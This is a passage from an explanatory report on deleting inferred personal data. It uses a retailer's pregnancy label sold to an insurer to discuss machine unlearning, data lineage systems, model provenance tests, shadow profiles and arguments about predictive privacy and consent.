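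Quan and colleagues report that their student models were about as accurate as those from standard methods. But each label comes from one or two teacher shards instead of ten, and the company must choose this design before training. A retailer and an insurer could use the design together only if the retailer told the insurer which shards had produced each label. A retailer that sells a plain list of names has no reason to include that information.

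### Deletion that covers data passed to others

Both kinds of unlearning concern the model and ignore everything else a company did with the data. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, define deletion for the whole company, using tools from cryptography. They compare two worlds. In the real world Maya gives the retailer her data and later has it deleted. In the ideal world she never contacts the retailer at all. An observer then looks at two things: everything in the retailer's memory, and everything that other parties have received from it. The retailer is deletion-compliant if, for every test the observer could run,

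| P(test = 1 in the real world) − P(test = 1 in the ideal world) | ≤ a negligible amount

Maya's retailer fails as soon as it sells the label, because in the ideal world the insurer's list would not include her. Garg and colleagues therefore add a conditional version for companies that share data. A company meets it if its own handling would leave no trace, assuming the recipients also delete properly when told to. If data then survive somewhere, a recipient is at fault. The retailer could meet this version by forwarding Maya's request, but the insurer would also have to remove the label's effect on its model.

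The strict version goes beyond some laws and conflicts with others. California requires data brokers to keep enough information to recognise people whose files they have deleted. In the ideal world no such entry would exist, so a broker that follows the law fails the test. The paper suggests a looser variant that lets a company keep a record that it deleted something, but not of what it deleted. The definition also assumes an honest company, since a dishonest one could keep a secret copy.

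In *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, Godin and Lamontagne (2022) object that the definition mixes deletion with privacy. It requires that no outsider can ever tell that the data were there, which rules out any service where information flows between users. They propose a definition of deletion alone, which more systems can meet and companies can combine with separate privacy rules.

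Computer scientists also disagree about whether differential privacy can replace unlearning. Differentially private training adds noise so that no single record can change the probability of any result by much. Garg and colleagues prove that a company that trains this way need not change its result after a few deletions. The error grows at most in proportion to the number of independent requests. If one request adds an error of 0.001, then 300 could add 0.3, on a scale where 1 means that an observer can always distinguish the result from one produced without the deleted data. Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a replacement because each record keeps some influence. That influence would be very hard to detect for Maya's single row, but a guarantee about single records gives almost no protection for the retailer's whole list of 6,000 labels.

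### Saved states and later releases

Methods that save partial results to speed up later deletions can gradually leak deleted records. Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, prove that an algorithm can satisfy approximate unlearning at every release and still reveal a deleted record to someone who sees enough releases. The usual definition applies to one published model at a time and allows the company to keep hidden internal states. If a hidden state still depends on the deleted record, each new release can reveal a little more about it.

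Suppose a leftover state makes some detail of each release come out one way 52.5% of the time if Maya's label was 1, and 47.5% of the time if it was 0. That gap is about what ε = 0.1 allows, and an observer would learn almost nothing from one release. But an observer who counted the outcomes of about 650 releases could guess the label correctly nine times in ten. A company that updates its model daily would publish that many in under two years.

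The proof shows that such algorithms exist, but it doesn't show that any company's system leaks this way. Chourasia and Shah conclude that a deletion method should keep no hidden states that depend on the data. A retailer that uses shards would at least have to delete the final shard model and every checkpoint saved after Maya's slice.

They also show that exact retraining can fail to protect a deleted record when people's deletion requests depend on what a model reveals. In their example, a database holds −2, 2 and a secret number that is either −1 or 1, and the "model" is the sum. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. If the secret was −1, the first sum is −1, both negative numbers are deleted, and the new sum is 2. If it was 1, both positive numbers are deleted and the new sum is −2. Someone who knows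 how people react can therefore work out the deleted secret number from the second sum alone.

A proven remedy is to protect the people who remain in the data as well as those who leave. If the training method is differentially private for the remaining records, other people's reactions can reveal only a limited amount about the deleted record.

### People who act together

Most tests of unlearning delete records at random, but real requests are unlikely to be random. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) studies two ways they can differ. People may act collectively, choosing whose data to remove with knowledge of the whole training set. They may also act adaptively, watching how the model changes before making the next request. The paper assumes requesters want to damage the model as much as possible, so its results describe a worst case.

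Its theory uses a model that memorises the answer for each group of people in its data and guesses for any group it has never seen, so deletions change its answers only when they remove a whole group. Suppose there are two groups of about 500 people each, with sizes that vary by chance, and 500 deletions are allowed. Someone acting alone has to guess which group is small enough to remove completely and succeeds about half the time. People who coordinate and know both sizes succeed about three quarters of the time, so they do 1.5 times as much damage on average. Adaptivity gave people acting alone a provable advantage of at least 6.4%, but it gave those who coordinated none when the company retrained from scratch, because they already knew everything they needed.

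Cianfarani and Cohen started with an image classifier that was trained on 25,000 pictures and was about 88% accurate. They deleted 9,000 of the pictures in batches of 1,000 and retrained the classifier after each batch.

| How requesters chose the pictures | Accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| The most valuable to accuracy, ranked once at the start | 81.6% |
| The most valuable to accuracy, ranked again after each batch | 62.7% |

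Adaptivity helped even a coordinated group here, perhaps because the one-off ranking was a rough approximation. Accuracy barely fell when the company used SCRUB, an approximate unlearning method, instead of retraining. That might make SCRUB attractive to companies, but stable accuracy could also mean the model has kept some of what it should have lost. The paper tested only one type of network on one dataset and did not let the company collect replacement data.

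The result weakens the earlier estimate that 300 removals would barely affect the insurer, because that estimate assumed the requests would come from random people. If a parents' group in one town persuaded all its members to request removal, the insurer could lose nearly everything it had learned about that town.

### Language models that relearn

Large language models are too expensive to retrain for each removal request, so researchers try to suppress what a model has learned by training it a little more. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that the suppressed material comes back easily. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two models behaved almost identically.

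Judged by its outputs, the model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. But when the team gave both models up to 500 steps of further training on Korean, the former bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A model that started from random weights and copied the same outputs was about as slow as the oracle, so the knowledge was still in the old weights. The same thing happened when the team tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

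Distillation could be a tool for removal. Researchers suppressed the unwanted ability with standard methods, then trained a new student on the suppressed model's outputs, and the student relearned the ability much more slowly. Another version, which needs less computation, adds noise to a copy of the suppressed weights and repairs the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation.

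The subliminal learning experiments described earlier support the same conclusion, since traits passed most readily to students that shared the teacher's starting weights. A company that wants to avoid passing on a trait should train the student from fresh weights.

How well a student forgets also depends on its teacher. *DUET* (2026) tested a teacher trained with gradient ascent, a crude method that makes a model do worse on the unwanted material. The student that learned from this teacher forgot poorly and lost much of its general knowledge. A student that copied only the teacher's behaviour on the unwanted material did better, but still worse than one whose teacher received its instructions in a prompt.

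Some newer methods build removal into distillation from the start:

- *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses the previous version of a model to teach the next one and sets the teacher's probability for every forgotten category to zero. This can remove a whole category, such as "expecting a baby", but not one customer's effect on the other categories. The next version also starts from the old weights, so the findings of Lee and colleagues give reason to test whether the category comes back.
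- *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) works when a company no longer has its training data. It trains a new generator so that its output, mixed with the data to forget, matches what the old model had learned. The generator then has to supply everything except the forgotten part. The company still needs a copy of the data it wants to forget, which is awkward if a person has already had them erased.

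None of these tests measures whether one person's record has been removed. Lee and colleagues state that their goal, removing an ability, differs from the privacy goal of matching a model trained without particular data. A language model might lose its ability to use Korean but keep a fact about Maya, or the reverse.

### Whether unlearning gives the law what it asks for

Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that policymakers expect too much of unlearning in generative AI. They distinguish two aims that are often confused, removing information from a model and stopping the model from producing it. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. A model retrained without Maya's record might still describe her as pregnant by generalising from other people's data, while a filter can block that statement without changing the model's weights.

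In Maya's case, unlearning leaves the stored labels in place, though the right to erasure applies most clearly to them, and it may remove an effect on the weights that the right does not cover.

Supporters of formal definitions can reply that the definitions were never meant to restate the law. Garg and colleagues present theirs as an option for what the law could reasonably expect or what future laws could require. They read the GDPR as covering the deletion of data but not of what a company derived from the data. Warnecke and colleagues read it as also covering derived data inside models. Garg and colleagues' reading is too narrow for an inferred label, which is very probably personal data itself, while Warnecke and colleagues' reading is too broad if a model is truly anonymous.

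Cooper and colleagues are writing about generative models, which are costly to retrain and can produce almost any statement. The insurer's model is small, so the insurer could meet the exact definition for Maya's row by retraining without it. To do the same for her training record at the retailer, the insurer would need new labels, and the retailer would first have to know which models had used the old ones.

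## Recording which data and models descend from an inference

When Maya asks for removal, the company has to work out which datasets and models her data reached. It can do this only if it has kept lineage, also called provenance, a record of the data and models used to make each item it holds. Engineers usually draw lineage as a graph whose nodes are records, labels, datasets and models. An arrow from one node to another means that the company used the first to make the second.

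### A deletion on Maya's graph

Suppose for now that the retailer and the insurer keep one graph between them. A deletion would then take four steps:

1. The companies mark the nodes that hold Maya's source data.
2. They follow the arrows forward and list every node they reach.
3. They sort the list so that each node comes after everything that went into it.
4. They work down the list and erase, recompute or leave each node.

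| Node | Made from | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's receipts | Her shopping | Erase |
| Her 64-number embedding | Her receipts | Erase |
| Her "expecting a baby" label | Her receipts and the retailer's model | Erase |
| The list sold in May | Everyone's labels | Erase her row |
| The insurer's saved training table | The list and the insurer's own records | Erase her row |
| The insurer's model | The training table | Recompute without her row |
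| The student model in the phone app | The insurer's model's scores | Recompute |
| The stranger's score | The insurer's model and the stranger's details | Recompute |
| Maternity pillows sold in April | Thousands of receipts | Leave |

The table omits the retailer's own model because that model helped produce Maya's label but was not built from her data, so no arrow leads to it from her receipts. The pillow total does descend from her receipts, but the retailer can leave it unchanged because one sale among thousands reveals nothing about her, and the retailer needs the true figure for its accounts. The sorting matters because if the insurer rebuilt the student model before its own model, the student would learn the old scores again.

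After an opt-out, the companies keep the existing nodes, but they may not draw new arrows from the label for the use Maya refused.

The search finds only what someone has recorded. An undeclared consumer, meaning a system whose use of the label was never recorded, has no arrow leading to it and would keep working as before.

### Setting Maya's term to zero

A list of descendants doesn't show which of them would exist without Maya. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced provenance expressions, which solve this problem for ordinary database queries. Each source row gets a symbol. The database multiplies two rows' symbols when a result needs both rows, and adds them when either would be enough.

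Suppose Maya lives with her sister, and each has bought maternity goods. Maya's receipt is labeled *m* and her sister's *s*. To delete Maya's receipt, the retailer sets *m* to zero and simplifies.

| Result | Rule | Expression | With *m* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya gets the label | Maya bought maternity goods | *m* | 0, so it disappears |
| The address gets a baby catalogue | Either sister bought maternity goods | *m* + *s* | *s*, so it survives |
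| The address counts as a "two-buyer household" | Both sisters bought maternity goods | *m* × *s* | 0, so it disappears |

A plain list of sources would give *m* and *s* for both the catalogue and the two-buyer tag, although only the catalogue survives. Green and colleagues made the same point with two results that both drew on rows *r* and *s* but had different expressions, 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. The term 2*r*² means the result can be obtained in two ways by using row *r* twice. Setting *r* to zero makes the first expression zero and reduces the second to 2*s*².

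*Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) states the general rule as a "Deletion Property", which requires the expression after a deletion to equal the old expression with the deleted facts set to zero. It proves this property for definitions of provenance that add up the different ways to derive a result. A retailer with such expressions could work out the effect of a deletion without rerunning its queries.

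Labels that depend on the absence of a record need more than addition and multiplication. If the retailer tags anyone with no purchases before May as a "new customer", erasing Maya's spring receipts could give her a tag she didn't have. *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes an add-on for the PostgreSQL database that uses a form of subtraction to handle queries for such labels. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) extended the expressions to totals and averages.

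### A label with thousands of weak sources

The method works well when a few rows determine a result, but every row in a model's training table has some effect on every score. If the retailer's April model learned from 200,000 customers and labelled 10,000 people, each label has 200,000 weak sources, and listing them for every label would take 2 billion entries.

The graph avoids that problem by making the model a node. It needs 200,000 arrows into the model and 10,000 out of it, or 210,000 in all. But a search from any of the 200,000 customers reaches all 10,000 labels, although removing one customer might change only a dozen. The objection is that a record linking every customer to every label is useless.

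That claim is too strong, because the graph still separates the models that used Maya's row from those that didn't, though it cannot rank them by how much her row mattered. A company can measure the row's effect by retraining without it and comparing the labels, or estimate the effect with training data attribution, the subject of *Traceprop* (2026). It can also group removal requests into one retraining, as the CNIL's guidance allows, and send out the labels that changed.

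### Rows or whole datasets

Tracking every row slows queries. Sen and colleagues found that their add-on made queries take about two to three times as long overall, in tests on databases of several gigabytes. At that rate, a retailer's four-hour nightly processing would take eight to twelve hours. Some of the older systems they reviewed no longer run on current software, so a company that had built its deletion process on one of them would have had to replace that system.

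Tracking only whole datasets is much less work, but it is too coarse for one person's request. The graph would have an arrow from the "loyalty purchases" table to each model that used it. Tracing Maya's request would lead to all of these models, including those trained on a copy from before she joined, and the next customer's request would lead to the same list.

A compromise is to track datasets and keep a list of the customer numbers in each version of each training table. At eight bytes a number, a list of 200,000 customers takes 1.6 megabytes, and a year of daily versions takes under 600 megabytes. The retailer could then look up which models it had trained on Maya's row, but it would still have to retrain them to find out what her row had changed.

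### Facebook's deletion framework

Facebook has published some of the best measurements of how data deletion fails inside a company. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at the company that makes developers state, for each new kind of link between two pieces of data, what should happen when one of them is deleted. For example, deleting a photo should also delete the image file, but not the account of the person who posted it.

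Over about three months in 2019, developers at Instagram, which Facebook owns, created 70 new kinds of link that could store people's data. Without DELF, they had arranged for deletion in only 14 cases, or 20%. When DELF forced developers to choose a deletion rule, an expert reviewer agreed with 97.6% of 334 choices. At Facebook's scale, the remaining errors still came to about two a day.

DELF also checks the choices against patterns in the data. If a company always creates two items at the same moment, it should probably delete them together. These checks could classify about three quarters of the link types and were right 95% of the time. The system found thousands of omissions that developers then fixed.

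Deleting too much is also a danger. In 2018 a faulty rule erased hundreds of millions of videos, and more than ten engineering teams spent 70 days recovering what they could. DELF therefore keeps a log that engineers can use to undo a deletion.

Facebook's policy allows 90 days for a deletion and up to 90 more for backups. Google Cloud promises to erase all copies within 180 days, according to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026). Descendants are harder to define than copies, though. DELF covers databases in which a program can find and delete a single row, but not the data warehouses that companies use for analysis and machine learning, where looking up one person's rows can take too much computation. Maya's label would very likely be stored in such a warehouse for most of its existence.

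### A database that tracks owners

*K9db* (Dak Albab, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds deletion into the database. The developer marks which tables describe people and which links imply ownership. The database identifies the owner of every row, stores each person's rows together and encrypts them with that person's key. When someone leaves, the database deletes their rows and destroys the key, which also makes old backups of those rows unreadable.

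Dak Albab and colleagues tested K9db on a copy of a discussion site with 15,000 users. For the 1,000 users with the most data, a deletion took 45 milliseconds on average. Ordinary page requests were mostly as fast as on a standard database. They contrast this with earlier work in which adding strict tracking to existing databases slowed them by up to five times. However, K9db used 197 megabytes of memory for a 61-megabyte database, about twice as much as a common caching set-up.

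They also annotated Shuup, an online shop program whose developers had written 4,000 lines of code for privacy requests. That code anonymised customers' default addresses but missed their earlier ones. The K9db version covered both.

A record of who owns data doesn't show everything derived from it. K9db would erase the label in Maya's profile because the row is hers. It also updates the query results it stores for speed. But if the retailer exports a training table and builds a model elsewhere, the database has no record of the model.

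### Meta's controls on data flow

Meta, Facebook's parent company, later turned to controlling where data may go. It had combined access checks with lineage, but staff still had to audit too many individual datasets, according to Meta (2024). Its newer system, Policy Zones, tags a dataset, for example as "messaging data", and blocks uses that the tag doesn't allow. Anything engineers make from the dataset must carry restrictions at least as strict.

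The tags also apply to models. In an example from Meta (2025), a spam filter trained on messaging data gets the messaging tag, as does anything the training process writes out. Meta's system covers millions of datasets and checks tens of millions of data flows a day. If Maya's retailer had a similar system with a "pregnancy" tag, it could stop engineers from feeding the label into a credit model.

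It could not find Maya, however. Meta checks a training run as a whole and not the individual rows it reads, so the tag identifies a model as built from messaging data without recording whose. Two further weaknesses matter for inferences:

- **Tags spread too far.** A query that touches a tagged table by accident passes the tag to its output, which Meta calls "label creep". Staff can stop a tag from spreading under set rules, sometimes after human review. A mistaken decision to drop the tag would free the inference for other uses.
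- **Some code is opaque.** The system follows data through standard database queries. General-purpose code is harder to trace, and for some of it Meta still keeps the data physically separate.

To place the tags, Meta first needs a map of its data flows. Meta (2025) explains how it draws one, using religion in its dating service as the example. Software analyses code and queries, reads the settings of training runs, and compares samples of what enters and leaves a program. If "Buddhist" goes in and "Buddhist" comes out, the match is strong evidence of a flow. If two religions go in and the number 2 comes out, the software finds no match and marks the link as low-confidence for a person to check. Comparing values would likewise find no match between "folic acid" and the inference "expecting a baby", so the retailer would depend on the analysis of code and queries.

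Meta spent several years cataloguing its data before it could build its data lineage graph. The graph now has billions of edges across Meta's websites, warehouse and AI systems, according to *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026).

### Where the record stops

Practitioners at other companies describe much less complete records. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 people in the EU who work on machine learning systems or their legal compliance. Participants said they could remove a record from a main table while traces stayed in derived features, old datasets and extracts. They called traceability "partial at best". One said that to reconstruct a dataset's history they would have to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools", and another's team drew lineage diagrams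 only after something had gone wrong. The sample is small and the researchers could not inspect the companies' systems, but most participants worked for large firms, which can best afford good records.

Two open standards could help different tools share their records. W3C PROV, from the body that sets web standards, describes items, the activities that used or produced them, and the people or organisations responsible. It can record, at any level of detail, that one item derives from another. OpenLineage is narrower and more practical: each time a data-processing job runs, the job sends a message that names itself, the run, and the datasets it read and wrote.

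A company that uses PROV or OpenLineage still has to create the lineage records. PROV is a vocabulary, so the effort it takes depends on how much the company chooses to record. OpenLineage messages describe datasets and their columns, but a company needs to track individual rows to handle one person's request. Neither standard requires a company that receives a lineage record to act on a deletion.

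The most serious objection to lineage is that each system described here belongs to a single company, so the retailer's graph ends with an arrow to the insurer, and the insurer's begins with a file from the retailer. A shared graph is unlikely because it would expose each company's business to the other. The two could instead keep separate graphs and agree on a common number for each row that passes between them.

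### What published models declare about their origins

A bill of materials, which lists a product's components, can also document a model. Two formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. A bill for the insurer's model could name the retailer's list as training data, but it would not name the people on the list.

Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Developers can declare a new model's parent, the model it descends from, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite earlier research in which more than 60% of models documented no parent.

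Even simpler metadata fields are often empty. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found a usable tag for a model's task, such as text generation, on only 49.2% of the models it collected. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) rebuilt models' family trees by combining each model's declared parent with its other tags and description page, because no single field was complete.

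Even a complete family tree of models would leave out Maya's case. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights. The insurer trained its model from scratch on the retailer's labels, so under this definition the model has no parent. Neither does a student model that learned only from a teacher model's answers.

### Testing whether one model came from another

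Where records are missing, investigators can look for signs of descent in the models themselves. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares samples of two models' weights. Further training usually changes the weights only slightly, so a descendant still resembles its parent. The tool samples 100–300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes, and estimates the probability that the model came from each candidate parent. It names a parent only if that probability is at least 0.90, because a false accusation does more harm than a missed match.

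In a test on models whose publishers had documented their origins, the tool picked the right parent for all 13 and raised no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs. Because these samples are small, the results are still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 3% and a miss rate of up to about 20%, assuming the pairs were independent. Such tests can also fail when someone deliberately disguises a model's origins.

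Image generators are harder to place in a family tree. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared 18 models and found a correlation of 0.46 between the similarity of their fingerprints and their distance on the documented tree. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly.

In 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in a model from the Chinese company Huawei and one from its competitor Alibaba. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the figure for days before someone compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

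Weight tests cannot detect distillation, because a student model need not share any weights with its teacher. The retailer's mistakes would be a better clue to the origins of the insurer's model. The retailer wrongly flagged many customers aged 55 to 64, so if the insurer's model also predicts babies for that age group, it probably learned from the retailer's labels or from another source with the same fault.

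### Marked data and membership tests

A seller can plant evidence in its data that can help show whether a buyer's model was trained on it. Suppose the retailer picks 20 small postcodes, tosses a coin for each, and leaves every customer in the heads postcodes off the list it sells. A model trained on the list should then score those postcodes lower. Later, the retailer obtains the insurer's average score for each postcode and checks whether low scores match heads and high scores match tails. If the insurer never used the list, each postcode has a 50% chance of matching, and 16 or more of the 20 would match about 0.6% of the time.

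Using a different set of tosses for each buyer would also help identify which one passed the list on. The mark works by omission, so it gives nobody a false label. Adding invented customers would be simpler, but the insurer matched the list against its own customers and would have dropped any name it didn't recognise. The insurer could also accidentally weaken the mark by merging small postcodes into larger areas.

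Marks show that a model used a list. Membership tests check whether it used one person's row, by testing whether the model fits that row better than it would without training on it. This is hard to detect in the insurer's simple model, because one row in 200,000 barely changes its weights. It is easier to detect in a large model that memorises rare records.

The reliability of a result depends on the test's error rates. Suppose a test flags 10% of the people whose rows a company used and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, it would flag 10 correctly and 9 wrongly. A positive result would be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and the test would miss 90 people whose data was used. Maya could use such a test as a reason to ask questions, but not as proof.

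### The log as personal data

Good records create their own privacy problem. If the retailer keeps a list of the customer numbers behind "expecting a baby", anyone who can link the numbers to people can see who had the label, even long after the label field has been emptied. The list is personal data and very probably health data. DELF's restoration logs have the same weakness, because they hold a copy of what the person deleted for a limited time.

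The companies can reduce the risk by logging a random number for each row and separately storing the key that links those numbers to people. A hash of a phone number would be a poor substitute, because a computer can hash all 10 billion ten-digit numbers and look for the match.

The log also has to be kept longer than the data it describes. If the retailer destroys Maya's key in July and the insurer finds an old copy of the list in October, nobody can tell which row was hers. The retailer should therefore delete the key only after every recipient has confirmed deletion. California makes a similar compromise by requiring data brokers to keep hashed lists of the people whose data they have deleted.

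### What a seller and a buyer would have to exchange

A deletion could pass from a broker or retailer to its buyer without a shared graph, if the two had exchanged the right numbers at the time of the sale. For Maya's label, the exchange might look like this:

| Moment | Retailer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Sale in May | Sends the names with a list number, a random number for each row, the version of the model that made the labels, and the uses that customers agreed to | Stores the list number with every table and model that uses the list, and the row numbers with every table |
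| Maya's request in July | Sends the list number, her row number and an instruction to erase | Finds the row and follows its own graph forward |
| Follow-up | Keeps the request open until an answer arrives | Forwards the request to anyone to whom it resold the label, using the row numbers from that sale |
| Answer | Records the answer and can tell Maya | Reports each descendant as erased, retrained, filtered or kept, with a date, a version number and a reason for anything kept |
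| Close | Destroys the key to her row number | Does the same |

The instruction would need two other forms. If the retailer rebuilds its model after a deletion, it also has to send corrected labels for other people. If nobody on the list had validly consented, the retailer has to recall the whole list, and this insurer would have to give up its model.

A 16-byte number for each row would add less than 100 kilobytes to a list of 6,000 people. Disclosure would be harder, because the insurer would have to tell a supplier which models it had built, and the retailer could not check the answer. A contract could instead have the insurer send the detailed answer to an independent auditor, who could compare the reported version numbers with the models the insurer is running.

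## Inferring the same thing again from other people's data

Suppose that, at Maya's request, the retailer and the insurer erase her receipts, her embedding and every copy of the label, and retrain every model that used her row. In September she buys ginger tea and a maternity dress and gives her loyalty number at the till. The retailer's model scores the new purchases at 0.84, above the cut-off, and the retailer labels her "expecting a baby" again.

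The retailer didn't need the data it had deleted. Its model had learned from other customers what expectant parents buy, so Maya's new purchases were enough. A data broker could make a similar guess without seeing any purchases. After erasing her file, it could buy a new address list and find that 3% of women her age on streets like hers are expecting, compared with 2% elsewhere. If it listed all these women as likely parents, it would be wrong about 97 in every 100, but an advertiser using the list would still reach a higher share of expectant parents than with a random mailing.

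### Why a lasting opt-out needs a record

After deleting the old label, the retailer is still allowed to infer a new one, so Maya also needs a lasting way to refuse new labels. The retailer can respect her refusal only if it keeps a list of people who refused, as California requires data brokers to do.

The retailer would have to check its list before running the model. Its software would look up Maya's loyalty number or phone number and skip the scoring if it found a match. Checking afterwards would be too late, because the retailer would already have made the guess.

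Even a well-kept list would miss Maya if she joined again with a new email address. An entry reading "no pregnancy predictions" would hint at what she wanted to keep private, so one refusal covering all inferences is safer. The list also binds only the retailer. The insurer can still score her from her age, her postcode and the question she asked about her policy, so she would have to send a refusal to every company that could make the guess, including those she has never heard of.

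### Shadow profiles

A shadow profile is a set of facts about a person that a social network works out from what other people share. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) tested whether such profiles could be built, using public data from Friendster, a network that preceded Facebook.

Their first experiment used about a million members who had stated which genders they were interested in. The team hid some of these answers and trained a model to guess them from the profiles of members up to three friendship links away. It scored the guesses with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guesses no better than chance and 1 for perfect ones. The guesses improved as more members made their answers visible. On the team's fitted trend, raising the visible share from 10% to 90% would add about 0.19 to the score for gay men and less than 0.02 for straight men. Gay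 men who said nothing therefore lost the most privacy when other people shared their answers. The model did much worse with gay women. Up to 60% of the women it identified as gay were gay, but it found only 2–4% of the gay women in the data.

The second experiment concerned people outside the network. Friendster numbered its members in the order they joined, so the team could treat later members as people who had not yet signed up. It then proceeded as follows:

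1. It trained a model on the early members, using only facts about their friends.
2. It assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of the early members had shared their contact lists, which would show the network whom they knew outside it.
3. It used the model to guess the sexual orientation of the outsiders who appeared on those lists.

The model's guesses improved as the network grew. When 60% of people were in the network and 90% of them shared their contacts, the model was right about 52% of the outsiders who had at least one friend inside. Always guessing "straight man" would have done nearly as well, since straight men made up 47% of the people in the first experiment.

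Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, found that the size of the network and the sharing of contact lists multiply each other's effect. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, used members' email contacts to work out which non-members knew each other. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, estimated that eight or nine of a person's social ties alone could supply about 95% of the highest possible accuracy in predicting that person's online activity. This is a theoretical limit on predicting activity, and it gives little indication of how well anyone could guess a pregnancy.

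None of these studies shows that a company builds shadow profiles. According to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, Garcia used only basic public information and claimed only that platforms could build them. But Facebook did collect some of the data that could be used to do so. Sarigol and colleagues describe a bug, revealed in 2013, which showed that the company had gathered people's email addresses and phone numbers from other users' contact lists. Facebook officials replied that members had submitted the lists voluntarily, but the people on the lists had not provided the information themselves.

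Maya's retailer could do something similar with its baby registries. If her sister created one and added Maya's email address to the guest list, the retailer could work out that Maya was buying for her sister. It would then correct the false label, but only by making another inference from information Maya had not supplied.

### Predictive privacy

The philosopher Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, argues that prediction is a separate kind of privacy threat. A company predicts something about Maya by comparing what it knows about her with what many other people have disclosed. This differs from stealing confidential data, which people have worried about since the 1960s, and from putting names back on anonymised records, which they have worried about since the 1990s. Mühlhoff defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting personal information about someone without their knowledge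 or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment.

A minority of people who share sensitive facts can therefore make everyone else predictable. Suppose the retailer learned from 4,000 customers with registries. If half of them had refused, the random error in the model's weights would have grown by about 41%. If nine in ten had refused, it would have roughly tripled. Maya's own refusal makes no difference to the model, which might still be usable in either case if the customers who stayed were similar to those who left.

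The training data also work without names, so anonymising them does not help Maya. Methods that hide each person's contribution to a model do not help her either. *You Still See Me* (2024) points out that companies choose these methods because they preserve general patterns, and that knowing about people like you helps an AI system home in on you.

Mühlhoff concludes that each person who consents to sharing data also decides for others, and wants affected groups to be able to exercise rights of access, correction and deletion collectively. Mühlhoff uses the term "prediction gap" for the step from a pattern in a population to a bet on one person, and considers it wrong to treat people unequally because of that bet, however accurate the model is. The definition does not require the prediction to be correct, so it covers the many customers whom the retailer wrongly labels. It is also very broad,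 because even a voucher for prams counts as unequal treatment.

### The argument that individual control fails

The US law professor Daniel Solove draws a more sweeping conclusion. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, published in October, argues that inference defeats laws which rely on people controlling their own data. The argument has four steps:

1. Most privacy laws tell people what data a company collects and let them decide whether to share it.
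2. Companies can infer further facts, including sensitive ones, from the data that people agree to share.
3. People cannot foresee these facts, because AI finds patterns that humans do not see.
4. Agreeing to share the data is therefore not a decision about the inferred facts, so people lack the control that the law promises them.

For the second step, Solove cites a review of 327 studies that inferred traits such as age, income, health and religion. Other studies used Facebook likes to infer people's political party with 85% accuracy and their race with 95%. The best-known example closely resembles Maya's story. In 2012 the journalist Charles Duhigg reported that the retailer Target was identifying pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. Solove also borrows the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman's term "inference economy" for an economy in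 which organisations use AI to learn more about people than those people supplied, and to learn about others as well.

Solove's second argument concerns laws that protect sensitive data more strictly than ordinary data. If a company can infer people's health from their shopping records, lawmakers must either treat those records as sensitive, along with nearly everything else, or leave them unprotected and let companies get around the rule.

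Some steps in the argument are weaker than others. Consent is only one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data, though Solove describes the law as requiring opt-in consent, and Maya can object to direct marketing whatever ground the retailer uses. The third step is weaker for guesses that a company makes on purpose. The retailer could state in its privacy notice that it predicts pregnancy, and Colorado's rules generally require consent for that kind of inference. Even with that notice, Maya would have no say over what the registry customers share. The argument is therefore stronger if it relies on other people's data than if it relies on the inference being a surprise.

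### Whether AI can infer everything from everything

Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, accept that inference is a serious problem but reject the idea that AI can infer anything about a person from any data. They use "privacy nihilism" for the view that lawmakers should therefore give up on categories such as health data. In their account, many striking results come from "conceptual overfitting", in which developers force a complex idea to fit whatever data are easy to get. They find it at three stages:

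- **Collecting data.** Developers search where data are plentiful, like the drunk in the old joke who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.
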